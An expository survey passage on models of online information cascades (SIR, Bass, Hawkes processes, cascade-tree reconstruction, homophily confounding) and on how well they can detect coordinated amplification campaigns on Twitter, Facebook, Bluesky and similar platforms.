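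The Twitter simulations suggest that low infectiousness can explain why most outbreaks are small. A low repost rate, combined with a few enormous audiences, produces both the many small outbreaks and the rare large ones. Lerman had dismissed this explanation, arguing that people can hardly find everything on social media uninteresting, but people read and enjoy many posts that they never pass on.

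For a given size, the simple model's cascades still varied much less in shape than real ones. Letting some posts be more infectious than others did not fix this, because it made the cascades larger without making those of equal size more varied. Goel and colleagues did not determine the cause. Coordinated accounts could be part of it, since the data covered every account that tweeted a relevant link, but so could differences in audience, time of day or topic.

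The method also hid the behaviour that hurt the model's performance on LiveJournal. When none of the accounts that a user followed had posted an item before, Goel and colleagues made that user the root of a new cascade. A repost by someone who had found the item through search or a news site therefore counted as a new cascade rather than a step the model could not produce. Such cascades were common, as roughly 622 million items produced about a billion cascades. Each user also appeared only once per tree, which hid self-promotion too. The SIR model did well on Twitter partly because it had to explain only spreading along links between different users.

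### Growth over time

The basic SIR equations describe only the curve of a cascade's reposts over time, which turned out to be a poor guide to the cascade's shape. Goel and colleagues sampled six large Twitter cascades, and the most star-like and the most chain-like had almost indistinguishable growth curves. An S-shaped curve may come from contagion or from a broadcast that people notice at different times.

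In *The Message or the Messenger?*, Chan, Lai and colleagues (2017) studied the signature times for 3,682 petitions on the Obama White House's site, but had no record of how people had heard of them. They treated sharp daily peaks as signs of broadcast, and found that these peaks made up a smaller share of the signatures on successful petitions than on unsuccessful ones. They inferred that the successful petitions had spread more from person to person. But if broadcast and person-to-person spread can grow at the same pace, smooth growth is weak evidence for that inference. A news story that runs for a week would also produce smooth growth.

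### Facebook's billion trees

Facebook records which post a user reshared, so researchers don't have to guess each reshare's parent. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) worked with Meta to study the roughly 1.02 billion posts that adults in the United States reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. For privacy reasons, they could analyse individual trees only for the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares. Those 1.2% of the trees accounted for 54.5% of the views.

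Most of the large trees were again shallow, at fewer than five steps deep. Pages, the accounts that celebrities, politicians and news outlets use, started about 6.5 million of them. A Page could have unlimited followers, while an ordinary user could have at most 5,000 friends. Large broadcasts on Facebook thus depended on who had access to a Page, which is a product decision rather than a property of the posts.

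Misinformation spread differently. About 114,000 of the large trees began with posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and ordinary users had started 89% of them. Those trees grew more slowly, and they were deeper and had higher structural virality than other trees of the same size. To explain this pattern, González-Bailón and colleagues point to Facebook's rules rather than the falsity of the posts. The rules reduced the visibility of Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted false material, but not of user accounts, so false posts travelled through friends.

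Under the same rules, a coordinated operator would have the same reason to use personal accounts and chains of reshares as ordinary people who believed the false posts, so the resulting shape cannot separate the two groups. Facebook in 2020 also suited link-based models unusually well. Apart from advertisements, a user's feed contained only posts from friends, followed accounts, Pages and Groups, so no recommender showed the photograph of the flooded ward to strangers like Emil. Even there, the user-to-user chains of the epidemic analogy were rare. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012) had earlier found very similar patterns across seven online services, from messaging platforms to networked games.

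### How much a misfit is worth as evidence

Ordinary users broadcast and promote themselves, and spreading between friends mostly stops after one step. On LiveJournal, 73.2% of all citations linked a user to a stranger or to their own earlier post, which breaks the models' assumption that content spreads between friends. Even if every citation by a coordinated network did the same, seeing one such citation would, by Bayes' rule, multiply the odds of coordination by at most $1/0.732$, or about 1.4. This limit treats all LiveJournal users as organic, and removing the suspected robots might raise it somewhat.

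If more than 70% of organic spreading on a platform like Twitter runs along links, the limit on how much a repost between strangers could multiply the odds that an account is coordinated would be above three. If one account in 800 belongs to a coordinated network, a factor of three and a third still leaves about 240 innocent accounts for every coordinated one. If an operator's accounts all follow one another, they would repost from strangers less often than ordinary users do, so such a repost would count slightly in favour of an account's innocence.

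The shape of a cascade has the same problem. If the operator's accounts all repost a campaign's post directly and nobody else picks it up, the cascade has only one generation. About nine in ten of the friend-to-friend cascades on LiveJournal also had only one generation, and the SIR simulations erred in the same direction on both.

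## Models that add an outside source

The SIR and independent-cascade models cannot produce reposts like Emil's. The simplest fix is to let some people act without an earlier post to prompt them. Marketing researchers needed the same fix long before social media existed, because a new product's first buyers have no earlier buyers to influence them, and because advertising also prompts people to buy.

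### The Bass model

Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, tied the timing of people's first purchases to the number of previous buyers and tested the idea on eleven consumer durables. If $N$ people will eventually buy and $A$ of them have done so, new adopters arrive at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(p + q\,\frac{A}{N}\right)(N - A)$$

The last factor counts the people who have yet to buy. Each of them buys at a rate $p$ whatever anyone else does, plus $q$ times the share of people who already own the product. Unlike SIR, the model can start with no buyers. If $q$ is zero, sales are highest at the start and then fall. If $q$ is larger than $p$, sales rise, peak when the share of buyers reaches $(q-p)/(2q)$, and then fall, so cumulative sales follow an S-shaped curve.

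If 10,000 accounts will eventually use a hashtag, with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.4$ per day, new users arrive at 100 a day at first, all through $p$. Once 1,000 accounts have used the hashtag, each remaining account joins at a daily rate of 0.01 through $p$ and 0.04 through imitation, so four in five new users are imitators. Over the whole course, about 9% of users join through $p$, a share given by $\frac{p}{q}\ln(1 + \frac{q}{p})$.

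Bass explained the two terms as innovative and imitative behaviour, but the equation applies both rates to everyone who has yet to buy rather than sorting people into innovators and imitators. The $p$ term covers whatever leads people to buy regardless of how many others already have, such as curiosity, a television advertisement or a salesman.

*Diffusion of New Products* reports that Bass's pattern has recurred across many products and countries. That is weak evidence of imitation, because S-shaped curves can arise without it. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, give the example of a product whose price falls steadily while the maximum prices people will pay are distributed in a bell curve. Each person buys when the price drops to their limit, so cumulative sales form an S-shaped curve even though nobody influenced anyone else.

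### Hawkes processes

The Bass equation describes only totals. A Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes proposed in 1971, describes the times of individual events, and seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. For posts, the expected number of new ones per hour at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \phi(t - t_i)$$

The background rate $\mu$ is the rate at which posts arrive from outside. Each earlier post, made at time $t_i$, raises the overall posting rate by an amount $\phi$ that shrinks as the post ages. Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, give an equivalent description in which every event is either an immigrant, which arrives on its own, or the offspring of one earlier event. Each immigrant and its descendants form a cluster.

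The area under $\phi$ is the branching ratio, the average number of posts that one post directly causes, which is called the reproduction number in epidemic models. A common choice is $\phi(\tau) = \kappa\theta e^{-\theta\tau}$, where $\kappa$ is the branching ratio and $\theta$ sets how fast a post's influence fades. If the outside source adds two posts an hour and $\kappa$ is 0.5, each of those posts leads to a cluster of two posts on average, counting itself, so the long-run rate is four posts an hour.

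In this form the process never runs out of people. In *SIR-Hawkes*, Rizoiu, Mishra and colleagues (2017) therefore multiplied the whole rate by the share of the population that has not yet posted, and called the result HawkesN. They also proved a link to SIR. In SIR, a person infected $\tau$ hours ago is still infectious with probability $e^{-\gamma\tau}$, so on average they infect others at a rate of $\beta e^{-\gamma\tau}$ times the susceptible share. This is the HawkesN term with $\theta = \gamma$ and $\kappa = \beta/\gamma$. A researcher who sees only when people reposted, and not when each person stopped being infectious, can treat the two models as nearly the same.

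The HawkesN rate and the expected SIR rate differ slightly because the repost times carry some information about recovery. Say Ana posts at noon, posts stay fresh for two hours on average, and Ben makes the first repost at three. Only 22% of posts are still fresh after three hours, so HawkesN gives Ana's post 22% of its original influence. But Ben could not have reposted a stale post, so Ana's must still have been fresh, and SIR gives it its full influence. Kong, Rizoiu and Xie (2020), in *Modeling Information Cascades with Self-exciting Processes via Generalized Epidemic Models*, showed that the HawkesN rate is therefore a lower bound on the expected SIR rate. They also extended the link between the two models to freshness times of any distribution.

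The link between SIR and the Hawkes process holds only when the background rate $\mu$ is zero. The Hawkes process adds this rate to SIR, but studies of repost cascades usually leave it out. *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes* (Kong, Calderon and colleagues, 2022), whose Hawkes-based classifier sorts accounts by the timing of retweets, describes the background rate as "normally considered 0 for reshare cascades". This choice is natural because platforms file every repost under an original post, so every repost seems to come from an earlier one.

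Leaving out the outside source also hides an operator. In the earlier example of an obscure author, 50 controlled accounts reposted on instruction and their followers added 50 more reposts, for a total of 101 accounts including the author. With $\mu$ at zero, the fit must treat all 100 reposts as offspring of the 101 posts, which gives a branching ratio of about 0.99 and makes the campaign look like word of mouth on the verge of taking off. The true ratio for the ordinary followers was 0.5.

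How well a model fits may still vary with automation. In one of the three Twitter datasets that Kong, Rizoiu and Xie studied, the exponential form of $\phi$ tended to fit larger, shorter cascades, and they found that bots could account for this. But a news alert that hundreds of people repost within minutes also produces a large, short cascade.

### Estimates from Twitter and YouTube

In *Information Diffusion and External Influence in Networks*, Myers, Zhu and Leskovec (2012) estimated how much of what Twitter users saw came from outside Twitter. From all of the roughly 3 billion tweets posted in January 2011, they chose 18,186 links, each tweeted by at least 50 users. They also collected the accounts followed by each of the roughly one million users who tweeted those links.

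Counting a tweet as social spreading whenever someone the user follows had already tweeted the link can overestimate spreading. Myers and colleagues tested this rule in a simulation that "infected" Twitter accounts at random, with no spreading between them. Once 10% of the accounts were infected, about 30% of the infections looked like diffusion because the chosen account happened to follow an infected one.

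Their model instead exposes users to a link in two ways. Each account a user follows that tweets the link exposes the user once, after a random delay. An unseen outside source exposes all users at the same rate, which may change from hour to hour. The chance that an exposure leads to a tweet rises with the number of exposures up to a peak and then falls. An algorithm estimates the outside rate while holding this exposure curve fixed, then the curve while holding the rate fixed, and repeats until both stop changing.

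On average, 71% of exposures came through the follower graph and 29% from outside. Myers and colleagues calculated the 29% from exposures, most of which led to no tweet, though they sometimes describe it as a share of mentions. The outside share was about 47% for political news (based on only 25 links), 44% for sport and 18% for entertainment and technology.

Myers and colleagues also looked at links about the shooting of US congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords. The estimated outside rate rose after each of four developments in the story. It rose twice after Arizona's governor signed a law to keep protesters away from the funerals. They connect the additional rise with groups that were organising counter-protests through Facebook and other sites. These groups were coordinating, apparently in the open, and they appeared in the model as an outside source, just as a news report did.

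The 29% is not an estimate of coordinated amplification. Myers and colleagues had removed links with blatant spamming, so their data lacked the most obvious campaigns. Their model also assumes that the outside source reaches everyone equally, whereas an operator reaches a fixed set of accounts. When those accounts repost one another, the model may count the reposts as social spreading.

The split also depends on how strong the modeller assumes peer influence is. *Modeling peer and external influence in online social networks* (2016) labels each user's activation in a cascade about a Croatian referendum as peer-driven or external. When the model's peer effect was reduced, external influence dominated even on an evening that otherwise came out as highly peer-driven.

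Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, had no network to work with. They studied the daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months, using a Hawkes process in which influence fades slowly, as $1/t^{1+\theta}$. The model predicts how views should decline after a peak:

| What caused the peak | Predicted decline | Most common exponent found |
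|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little sharing afterwards | $1/t^{1+\theta}$ | 1.4 |
| Outside shock, much sharing afterwards | $1/t^{1-\theta}$ | 0.6 |
| Word of mouth alone | $1/t^{1-2\theta}$ | 0.2 |

One value, $\theta = 0.4$, accounts for all three exponents. By day 10 after the peak, daily views have fallen to about 1/25 of their day 1 level in the first case, 1/4 in the second and 3/5 in the third. Sharing slows the decline because viewers keep bringing in new viewers after the shock.

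Crane and Sornette grouped the videos by the share of all views that fell on the busiest day. A video with most of its views on one day must decline fast, so the grouping helps produce the different exponents. The days before the peak provide a better test, because the model predicts a build-up only for word of mouth, and the videos with the slowest declines did show one. But they did not check the groups against a list of videos that YouTube had featured, so they had no direct evidence of what caused any peak.

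The method also leaves most videos unclassified. About 90% had little activity or views that looked random, leaving around 500,000 with a burst to classify. Crane and Sornette called the videos in the first row "junk" and named spam and chance among the possible causes. A campaign that nobody picked up would fall in that row, along with a video that readers forgot after a popular blog linked to it. A campaign that caught on would be in the second row, with the videos that YouTube had featured. An operator could also imitate the build-up in the third row by adding slightly more fake views each day.

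Most bursts probably have both internal and external causes. Roehner, Sornette and Andersen (2004), in *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences*, write that internal and external effects are "intimately entangled" most of the time. *Expecting to be HIP* (2016) argues that outside stimuli and the audience's reaction keep interacting for most online items, which is why their popularity can rise and fall several times.

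### Twenty starts or sixty

Suppose a message appears in 100 posts and a researcher wants to know how many began outside. As in the small author's cascade, the generations form a geometric series, and each start leads on average to $1/(1-n)$ posts if the branching ratio $n$ is below 1. *Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction* (2016) uses the same kind of series to predict how far a post will spread. With a branching ratio of 0.8, 20 independent starts give

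$$\frac{20}{1-0.8} = 100 \text{ posts}$$

and with a branching ratio of 0.4, 60 starts give

$$\frac{60}{1-0.4} = 100 \text{ posts}$$

The total is 100 whether 20 people found the message for themselves and others took it up eagerly, 60 accounts pushed a message that interested few people, or 100 controlled accounts persuaded nobody.

A large set of comparable messages would help a little. If the number of starts were fixed, the totals would typically differ from 100 by about 45 in the first case and about 11 in the second. The first varies more because long chains of reposts are unpredictable. But real messages also differ in appeal and in how many people start them, which spreads out the totals further.

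The timing of the posts gives more information. If the starts are spread evenly over a day, the 20 starts produce clusters of about five posts each, with gaps between them, while the 60 produce smaller clusters and a steadier flow. A researcher can fit a Hawkes process to the post times and estimate the branching ratio from the degree of clustering.

This only works if the starts come at a constant rate. Van den Bulte and Lilien repeat the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins. They are reacting to the rain, not to one another. A Hawkes process with a constant $\mu$ cannot represent a sudden outside cause like the rain, so fitting one would attribute the burst of umbrellas to contagion. A news story that breaks at noon would lead to the same error with posts.

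The obvious remedy is to let the background rate change over time. The average rate of posts, $m(t)$, then satisfies

$$m(t) = \mu(t) + \int_0^t \phi(t-s)\,m(s)\,ds$$

and for any curve $m(t)$ at all, a modeller can set $\phi$ to zero and choose $\mu(t) = m(t)$. The model then matches the curve exactly and includes no spreading. Weaker and stronger versions of $\phi$ will often match it too, each with its own $\mu(t)$. A steady ten posts an hour, for instance, fits a background rate of ten with no spreading, five with a branching ratio of 0.5, or two with a ratio of 0.8.

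Even with exact post times, researchers have to restrict how freely the background rate $\mu(t)$ moves. If it can take any form, it can spike at the moment of each post, and the fit improves without limit as the spikes narrow. Myers and colleagues estimated theirs at 20 points in time for each link and drew straight lines between them. They could also use the follower graph, which helps because an account with no exposed contacts must have found the link elsewhere. With post times alone, the estimated outside share depends heavily on how smooth the researcher assumes the outside source to be.

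### Doctors, salesmen and similar friends

Sociologists faced this problem in the 1950s. *Medical Innovation*, by Coleman, Katz and Menzel, followed doctors in four small Illinois cities as they began prescribing a new antibiotic, tetracycline. The study became a standard example of a new practice spreading through professional contacts.

Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed the data for 121 of the doctors over 17 months. For each month, they related a doctor's chance of first prescribing the drug to the number of the doctor's contacts, or of colleagues in a similar social position, who already prescribed it. They measured this exposure in four ways, and contagion appeared with each measure. The odds of adoption were two to three times as high for a doctor with the highest exposure as for a doctor with none.

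They then added the amount of advertising in three medical magazines, which the original study had not included. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, had advertised heavily and sent every physician in the country about two mailings a week during the first year. With advertising in the model, none of the four contagion effects remained statistically significant, while Lederle's advertising was significant or nearly so every time.

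The result casts serious doubt on the evidence for contagion, but it does not prove that colleagues had no influence. Lederle's advertising and the doctors' exposure to colleagues rose together, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.80, and 121 doctors are too few to separate their effects precisely. The doctors' own accounts are also mixed. When they listed where they had learned about the drug, 52% named salesmen as their first source and 10% named colleagues. For their last source before adopting it, 28% named colleagues and 5% named salesmen.

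Even with perfect data on advertising, there would still be the problem that friends resemble each other, partly because similar people tend to form ties, which sociologists call homophily. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, or they may have become friends on a roller-coaster because both love thrills, and each would have jumped alone.

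Shalizi and Thomas proved that observation alone cannot distinguish the two explanations if a hidden shared trait affects both the friendship and the behaviour. Joey's jump is evidence about his love of thrills. Because he and Ian are friends, it is also evidence about Ian's, so it helps to predict Ian's jump even if Joey has no influence on him. Recording what Ian did earlier does not remove this connection. Removing it requires either strong assumptions about the form of the relationships or measurements that capture the hidden trait well enough.

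Some researchers had hoped to use one-sided friendships to separate influence from similarity. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas similarity should work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people with a hidden trait and no influence between them, 5,000 times. Friends' past behaviour still predicted present behaviour, and the difference between the two directions was positive in about 77% of the runs, compared with the half expected by chance.

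Studies that trace spreading through professional ties have the same weakness. In *Innovation adoption*, Zhai, Ding and Zhang (2021) tracked citations of seven classic algorithms, treating co-authorship as the route for person-to-person spread. They found that broadcasting was stronger early on, but person-to-person spread later caught up or overtook it. Co-authors work on similar problems, though, so two of them may have learned the same algorithm from the same textbook rather than from each other.

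A network of controlled accounts is an extreme case of homophily. The hidden trait the accounts share is having the same operator, who makes them follow one another and tells them what to post. One account's repost then predicts the next one's very well, although neither account influenced the other.

### Experiments and known sources

An experiment is the most direct answer to these problems. A platform could hide Ben's repost from a random half of his followers and compare how many in each half shared the photograph. Because the split is random, hidden traits are balanced between the halves and the difference measures Ben's influence. Accounts that take instructions from an operator would post whether or not they had seen each other's posts, but so would people who had read the same newspaper. The experiment could therefore detect a common cause without identifying it. Outsiders can rarely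 run such a test.

Observational studies can measure more traits instead. Shalizi and Thomas describe work in which researchers matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 characteristics and compared those who had a friend on a new online service with those who had none. The matching removes only differences that those characteristics capture. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that linked people also tend to share surroundings, and that social network data seldom include enough detail to adjust for either problem.

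Shalizi and Thomas also suggest splitting a network into two random halves many times and testing whether one half's past behaviour helps to predict the other's, without using the links. Similarity between friends would not create a false result, but they expect the test to have little power to detect real influence. A news story that prompted people in both halves to act could also make it fail.

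Researchers sometimes still find contagion when they measure the outside source. Van den Bulte had found no clear contagion among the Illinois doctors. In *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011) studied a market in which companies were also advertising, and they did find contagion after controlling for marketing effort. Its strength depended on how heavily the earlier adopters used the product.

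An outside shock with a known date is easier still. *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* describes a website that had slightly less than one download a day until an interview was published. Downloads then jumped to several tens a day and declined slowly. Because the outside source is known, the decline shows how the audience responds to it.

For campaigns, the closest equivalent is a list of the operator's accounts. In 2018 Twitter released more than 9 million tweets by about 3,600 accounts that it had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts. Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (*Characterizing the Use of Images in State-Sponsored Information Warfare Operations*, 2019) took some 90,000 images that these accounts had posted and traced them across Twitter, Reddit, Gab and a politics board on 4chan. They fitted a Hawkes model to each image, with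 the Russian accounts as a separate stream of events. The background rates covered all sources missing from the data.

They estimated that the Russian accounts caused 2.3% of the images' appearances on Gab, 0.8% of those among other Twitter users and 0.2% of those on the 4chan board. Even these small figures may include coincidences, since a political rally could prompt a Russian account and then a Reddit user to post the same picture. More importantly, the method requires a list of the Russian accounts in advance. Without it, the model could not have separated their posts from the rest of Twitter.

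### What could be behind a large outside share

A news story, an advertisement, a recommender and a hidden operator can each produce a large outside share by making unconnected people post the same thing. Their timing might differ, since interest in news tends to jump and then fade, and an advertisement can stop abruptly when the money runs out. But an operator can choose any schedule, including one that follows the news. Zannettou and colleagues found that the Russian accounts' use of images peaked in the week before the far-right rally in Charlottesville in August 2017, when ordinary users also had reason to post about the rally.

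A recommender is the hardest source to classify because it promotes posts that already draw reactions. Its contribution therefore rises after a burst of reposts, and a Hawkes process will count part of that contribution as one post causing another. As recommended posts take up more of people's feeds, the branching ratio will increasingly measure the platform's choices as well as its users'.

A large outside share is not unusual either. After Myers and colleagues removed obvious spam from the Twitter data, nearly half of the exposures to political links still came from outside the network, and politics is where investigators most often look for campaigns. To narrow down the cause, investigators would need records of what the press published, along with the platforms' records of which advertisements ran and what the recommender showed to whom.

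## What platform data show about who passed a post to whom

Outsiders usually have no record of which account's post led each user to repost, which is even more basic than a record of what the recommender showed. Independent-cascade models generate trees of who passed a post to whom, so a full test needs real trees for comparison, and most platforms do not release any.

### Four accounts in a star

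Ana posts her photograph of a flooded ward at noon. Ben follows Ana and reposts it at 12:10. Dina follows Ben but not Ana, and reposts it at 12:30. Farid follows Ben and Dina, sees Dina's repost and reposts the photograph at 12:50. The cascade is a chain three steps deep.

Twitter (now X), Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads typically credit all three reposts to Ana, so a researcher who downloads the data sees a star in which all three people got the post from her. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) describes how hard it is to recover the real tree from such data. Facebook and Instagram give outsiders only the size of each cascade.

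In the real chain, three reposts led to two further reposts, so the reproduction number is about 0.67. A model fitted to the star would estimate zero, because no repost there led to another. The star also contains a link from Ana to Dina that is not in the follower graph, so the independent-cascade model gives it a probability of zero. A researcher without the follower graph would not notice the false link and would mistake the photograph's spread for a broadcast. Fifty friends passing a post down a chain would produce the same star as fifty controlled accounts reposting it on instruction.

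### Rebuilding the tree

Researchers who have the follower graph usually take a reposter's parent to be the most recent earlier sharer whom the reposter follows. This rule recovers the chain from Ana to Farid correctly, but it would give the same answer if Farid had scrolled past Dina's repost and shared the photograph from Ben's. An older method assumed that the "RT @name" text in a tweet named the person whose tweet the user had read, but Cinelli and colleagues describe that assumption as mostly inaccurate.

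The follower rule can't assign Emil a parent because he follows none of the people involved. Di Marco and colleagues leave such accounts disconnected, so one post can produce several separate trees. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) rebuilt Bluesky cascades with the same rule but attached these accounts to the original author. Emil's repost would therefore start a new tree in the first study and add to Ana's reach in the second.

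Deleted reposts cause a similar problem. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) uses repost data collected mostly after the fact, so its cascades omit reposts that users had since deleted. If Ben deleted his repost before the researchers collected the data, Dina would seem to have no source. An operator could exploit this by deleting the controlled accounts' reposts once real users had reposted the post.

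Some platforms keep better records of who passed a post to whom. On Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, the text of a repost can include the chain of usernames it came through. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (2026) uses these chains to trace the repost paths of 33,455 posts. Facebook records which reshare button each user pressed, and the study of its billion trees is based on that record.

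Even with a record of clicks, researchers have to choose whom to count as a user's parent. Suppose Farid opens Dina's reshare, taps through to Ana's original and shares the photograph from there. The button he pressed makes Ana his parent. Earlier researchers at Facebook would have linked him to Dina, because he clicked on her reshare first, but they acknowledged that when a user clicks on several reshares, it is unclear which one deserves the credit. A model of influence depends on what prompted Farid to share the photograph, and the button records only how he shared it.

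DeVerna and colleagues replace the single guess with a set of probabilities. Their method treats everyone who has already shared the post as a possible parent, whether or not the reposter follows them. It gives more weight to accounts with many followers and to accounts that shared the post recently. For a candidate $j$ with $F_j$ followers who shared the post $\Delta_j$ seconds earlier, the probability of being the parent is

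$$p_j = w\,\frac{F_j}{\sum_k F_k} + (1-w)\,\frac{\Delta_j^{-\alpha}}{\sum_k \Delta_k^{-\alpha}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on follower counts and a larger $\alpha$ favours more recent posts. The method then draws one parent for each reposter at random, and repeating the draw gives many possible trees for the same cascade.

Suppose Ana has 200 followers, Ben has 1,500 and Dina has 300. With $\alpha = 2$, Farid's possible parents have these probabilities:

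| Weight on follower counts | Ana | Ben | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11% | 32% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 11% | 46% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 61% | 29% |

The likeliest parent changes from Dina to Ben as the weight rises, and the data contain nothing that would settle which weight is right.

### How much the guess matters

DeVerna and colleagues sampled 10,000 Twitter cascades about the 2022 US midterm elections and used 4,710 Bluesky cascades from March 2024. They measured each account's influence by the number of reposts credited to it, first in the raw star-shaped cascades and then in 900 rebuilt networks per platform, covering nine settings of the two parameters. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the raw and rebuilt scores put the accounts in the same order. The correlation was 0.19 to 0.33 on Twitter and 0.45 to 0.61 on Bluesky.

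Rebuilding the trees also changed which accounts ranked as most influential. On Twitter, the raw and rebuilt lists of the top 5% of accounts shared only about a tenth of their combined members. On Bluesky, the overlap was at most about a third for any list shorter than the top quarter. Someone looking for the accounts that drive a campaign would therefore pick largely different suspects depending on whether they had rebuilt the trees.

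Part of this shift follows from the method. In the raw data, an account that only reposts gets no credit, so any method that allows reposters to be parents must move credit to them from the original posters. On Twitter, 91% of accounts gained a little influence. Nobody has the real trees to check against, and DeVerna and colleagues do not present their method as more accurate than the follower rule. The correlations measure how much the answer depends on the assumptions, not how far the raw data are from the truth.

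Groups of accounts were just as sensitive to rebuilding the network. A standard community-finding algorithm, run repeatedly on the same raw Twitter network, produced groupings with a median overlap of about 80%. Between raw and rebuilt networks, the overlap fell to about 25%. On Bluesky it fell from about 60% to 30%. This matters because investigators often look for coordinated accounts among tightly connected groups.

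DeVerna and colleagues also rebuilt 40,839 cascades of true and false news that spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral had reconstructed these with a version of the follower rule. For cascades of more than about 100 accounts, the old and new trees shared on average less than a fifth of their combined links. Two random draws from the new method with identical settings differed from each other about as much.

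Giving more weight to recency also made the cascades deeper and narrower and raised their structural virality. The researchers compared ten ways of rebuilding the trees on depth, breadth and structural virality, and 122 of the 135 comparisons were statistically significant. With tens of thousands of cascades, even small differences pass that test, so the low overlap in links is more informative. When an epidemic model seems to produce cascades that are too shallow, the reason may be the rule used to rebuild the trees it is compared with.

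### Comparing cascades of equal size

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral used the news cascades to argue that false news spreads farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than the truth. Larger cascades are usually deeper and broader whatever they are about, so Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, sampled true and false cascades of matching sizes. The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. False stories reached 100 people more often, but according to Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, the false and true stories that reached that many had spread in much the same way.

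Juul and Ugander also matched cascades by size for the Twitter videos, pictures, news and petitions that Goel and colleagues had studied, and the differences between those types persisted.

Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, explains why size alone can account for so much. Take an SIR model in a very large, fully mixed population, where accounts stop spreading a post at random times. While the post is spreading, the next event is a new repost with probability $R_0/(1+R_0)$ and a recovery with probability $1/(1+R_0)$. A finished cascade of four accounts always involves three reposts and four recoveries. Any particular order of these seven events therefore has the probability

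$$\frac{R_0^3}{(1+R_0)^7}$$

multiplied by the chance that those particular accounts were the ones to act, which does not depend on $R_0$. A chain of four and a star of four share the same $R_0$ factor, so it cancels when a researcher compares only cascades of four. A higher reproduction number makes large cascades more common, but it does not change their shapes at a given size. The same holds within the independent-cascade model, although the two models produce different mixtures of shapes from each other.

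If a campaign's post spreads by the same rule as ordinary posts and is merely less infectious, the shape of its cascade adds no information once its size is known. This need not hold exactly on real follower networks, where audiences are limited and uneven. Where it does hold, a detector that scores posts by depth or structural virality may only be measuring size. A difference in shape that remains after matching cascades by size points to a different rule of spreading, but petitions show that such a difference can be innocent.

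Matching also cannot correct a badly reconstructed tree. An error that affects true and false stories alike would leave the comparison fair, but an operator can choose which controlled accounts follow one another. Suppose fifty of them follow the author and each other, and repost one message a minute apart on instruction. The follower rule links each account to the one before it, producing a chain of 51 accounts with a structural virality of about 17. If the fifty follow only the author, the same rule produces a star with a structural virality just below 2. The two trees are the same size, and the accounts reposted the same message at the same times in both cases.

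### What recommended feeds do to peer contact

Like the models, the follower rule assumes that posts pass only along links, an assumption that fits Facebook less well now than it did in 2020. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2024) shows that recommended posts from unconnected sources made up 31.9% of US Feed views in the third quarter of 2024. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) gives 39.0% for the first quarter of 2026 and 36.6% for the second, while friends' posts made up about a fifth of views. These figures exclude advertisements and video watched outside the Feed. They also measure views rather than reposts, and people may be more willing to share a friend's post than a stranger's.

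DeVerna and colleagues cite an estimate that at least half of X's algorithmic "For You" feed comes from accounts the user does not follow. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the feed works in X's published code. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from followed and unfollowed accounts, predicts how the user will react to each, and ranks them. The code multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75 by default, but X can override that number in production, so outsiders can't tell how strongly the live system favours followed accounts.

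Bluesky offers a useful comparison because its default feed shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Failla, Mesina and Rossetti (2026), in *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky*, analysed 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes from February to September 2023. In 62.3% of these interactions, the user already followed the person who wrote the post. In another 12.2%, an account the user followed had already reposted or quoted it. The remaining quarter had no such route, though most of those posters were only two steps away in the follower graph. Even without a recommender as the default, then, users often engage with posts that did not reach them through accounts they follow.

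If reposts follow the same pattern as these other interactions, a repost with no visible route could multiply the odds of coordination by at most about four on Bluesky. This maximum uses the same limit as the LiveJournal calculation, and it would be lower on a platform that recommends more posts from strangers.

Crediting retweets to the original author can also distort such shares. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compares Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with its chronological feed, which drew only on followed accounts. The log of the chronological feed still contained about 4,800 accounts that participants did not follow, alongside 7,400 that they did, because it listed each retweet under the original author.

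Some models of spreading now include recommenders. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulates users with language models and distinguishes between suggesting accounts to follow and showing posts from strangers. Suggested accounts add links before the simulation starts, so an independent-cascade model can run on the enlarged network. Recommended posts change who sees what at every step without changing the network, so the model would need a separate way for users to see posts that doesn't depend on links.

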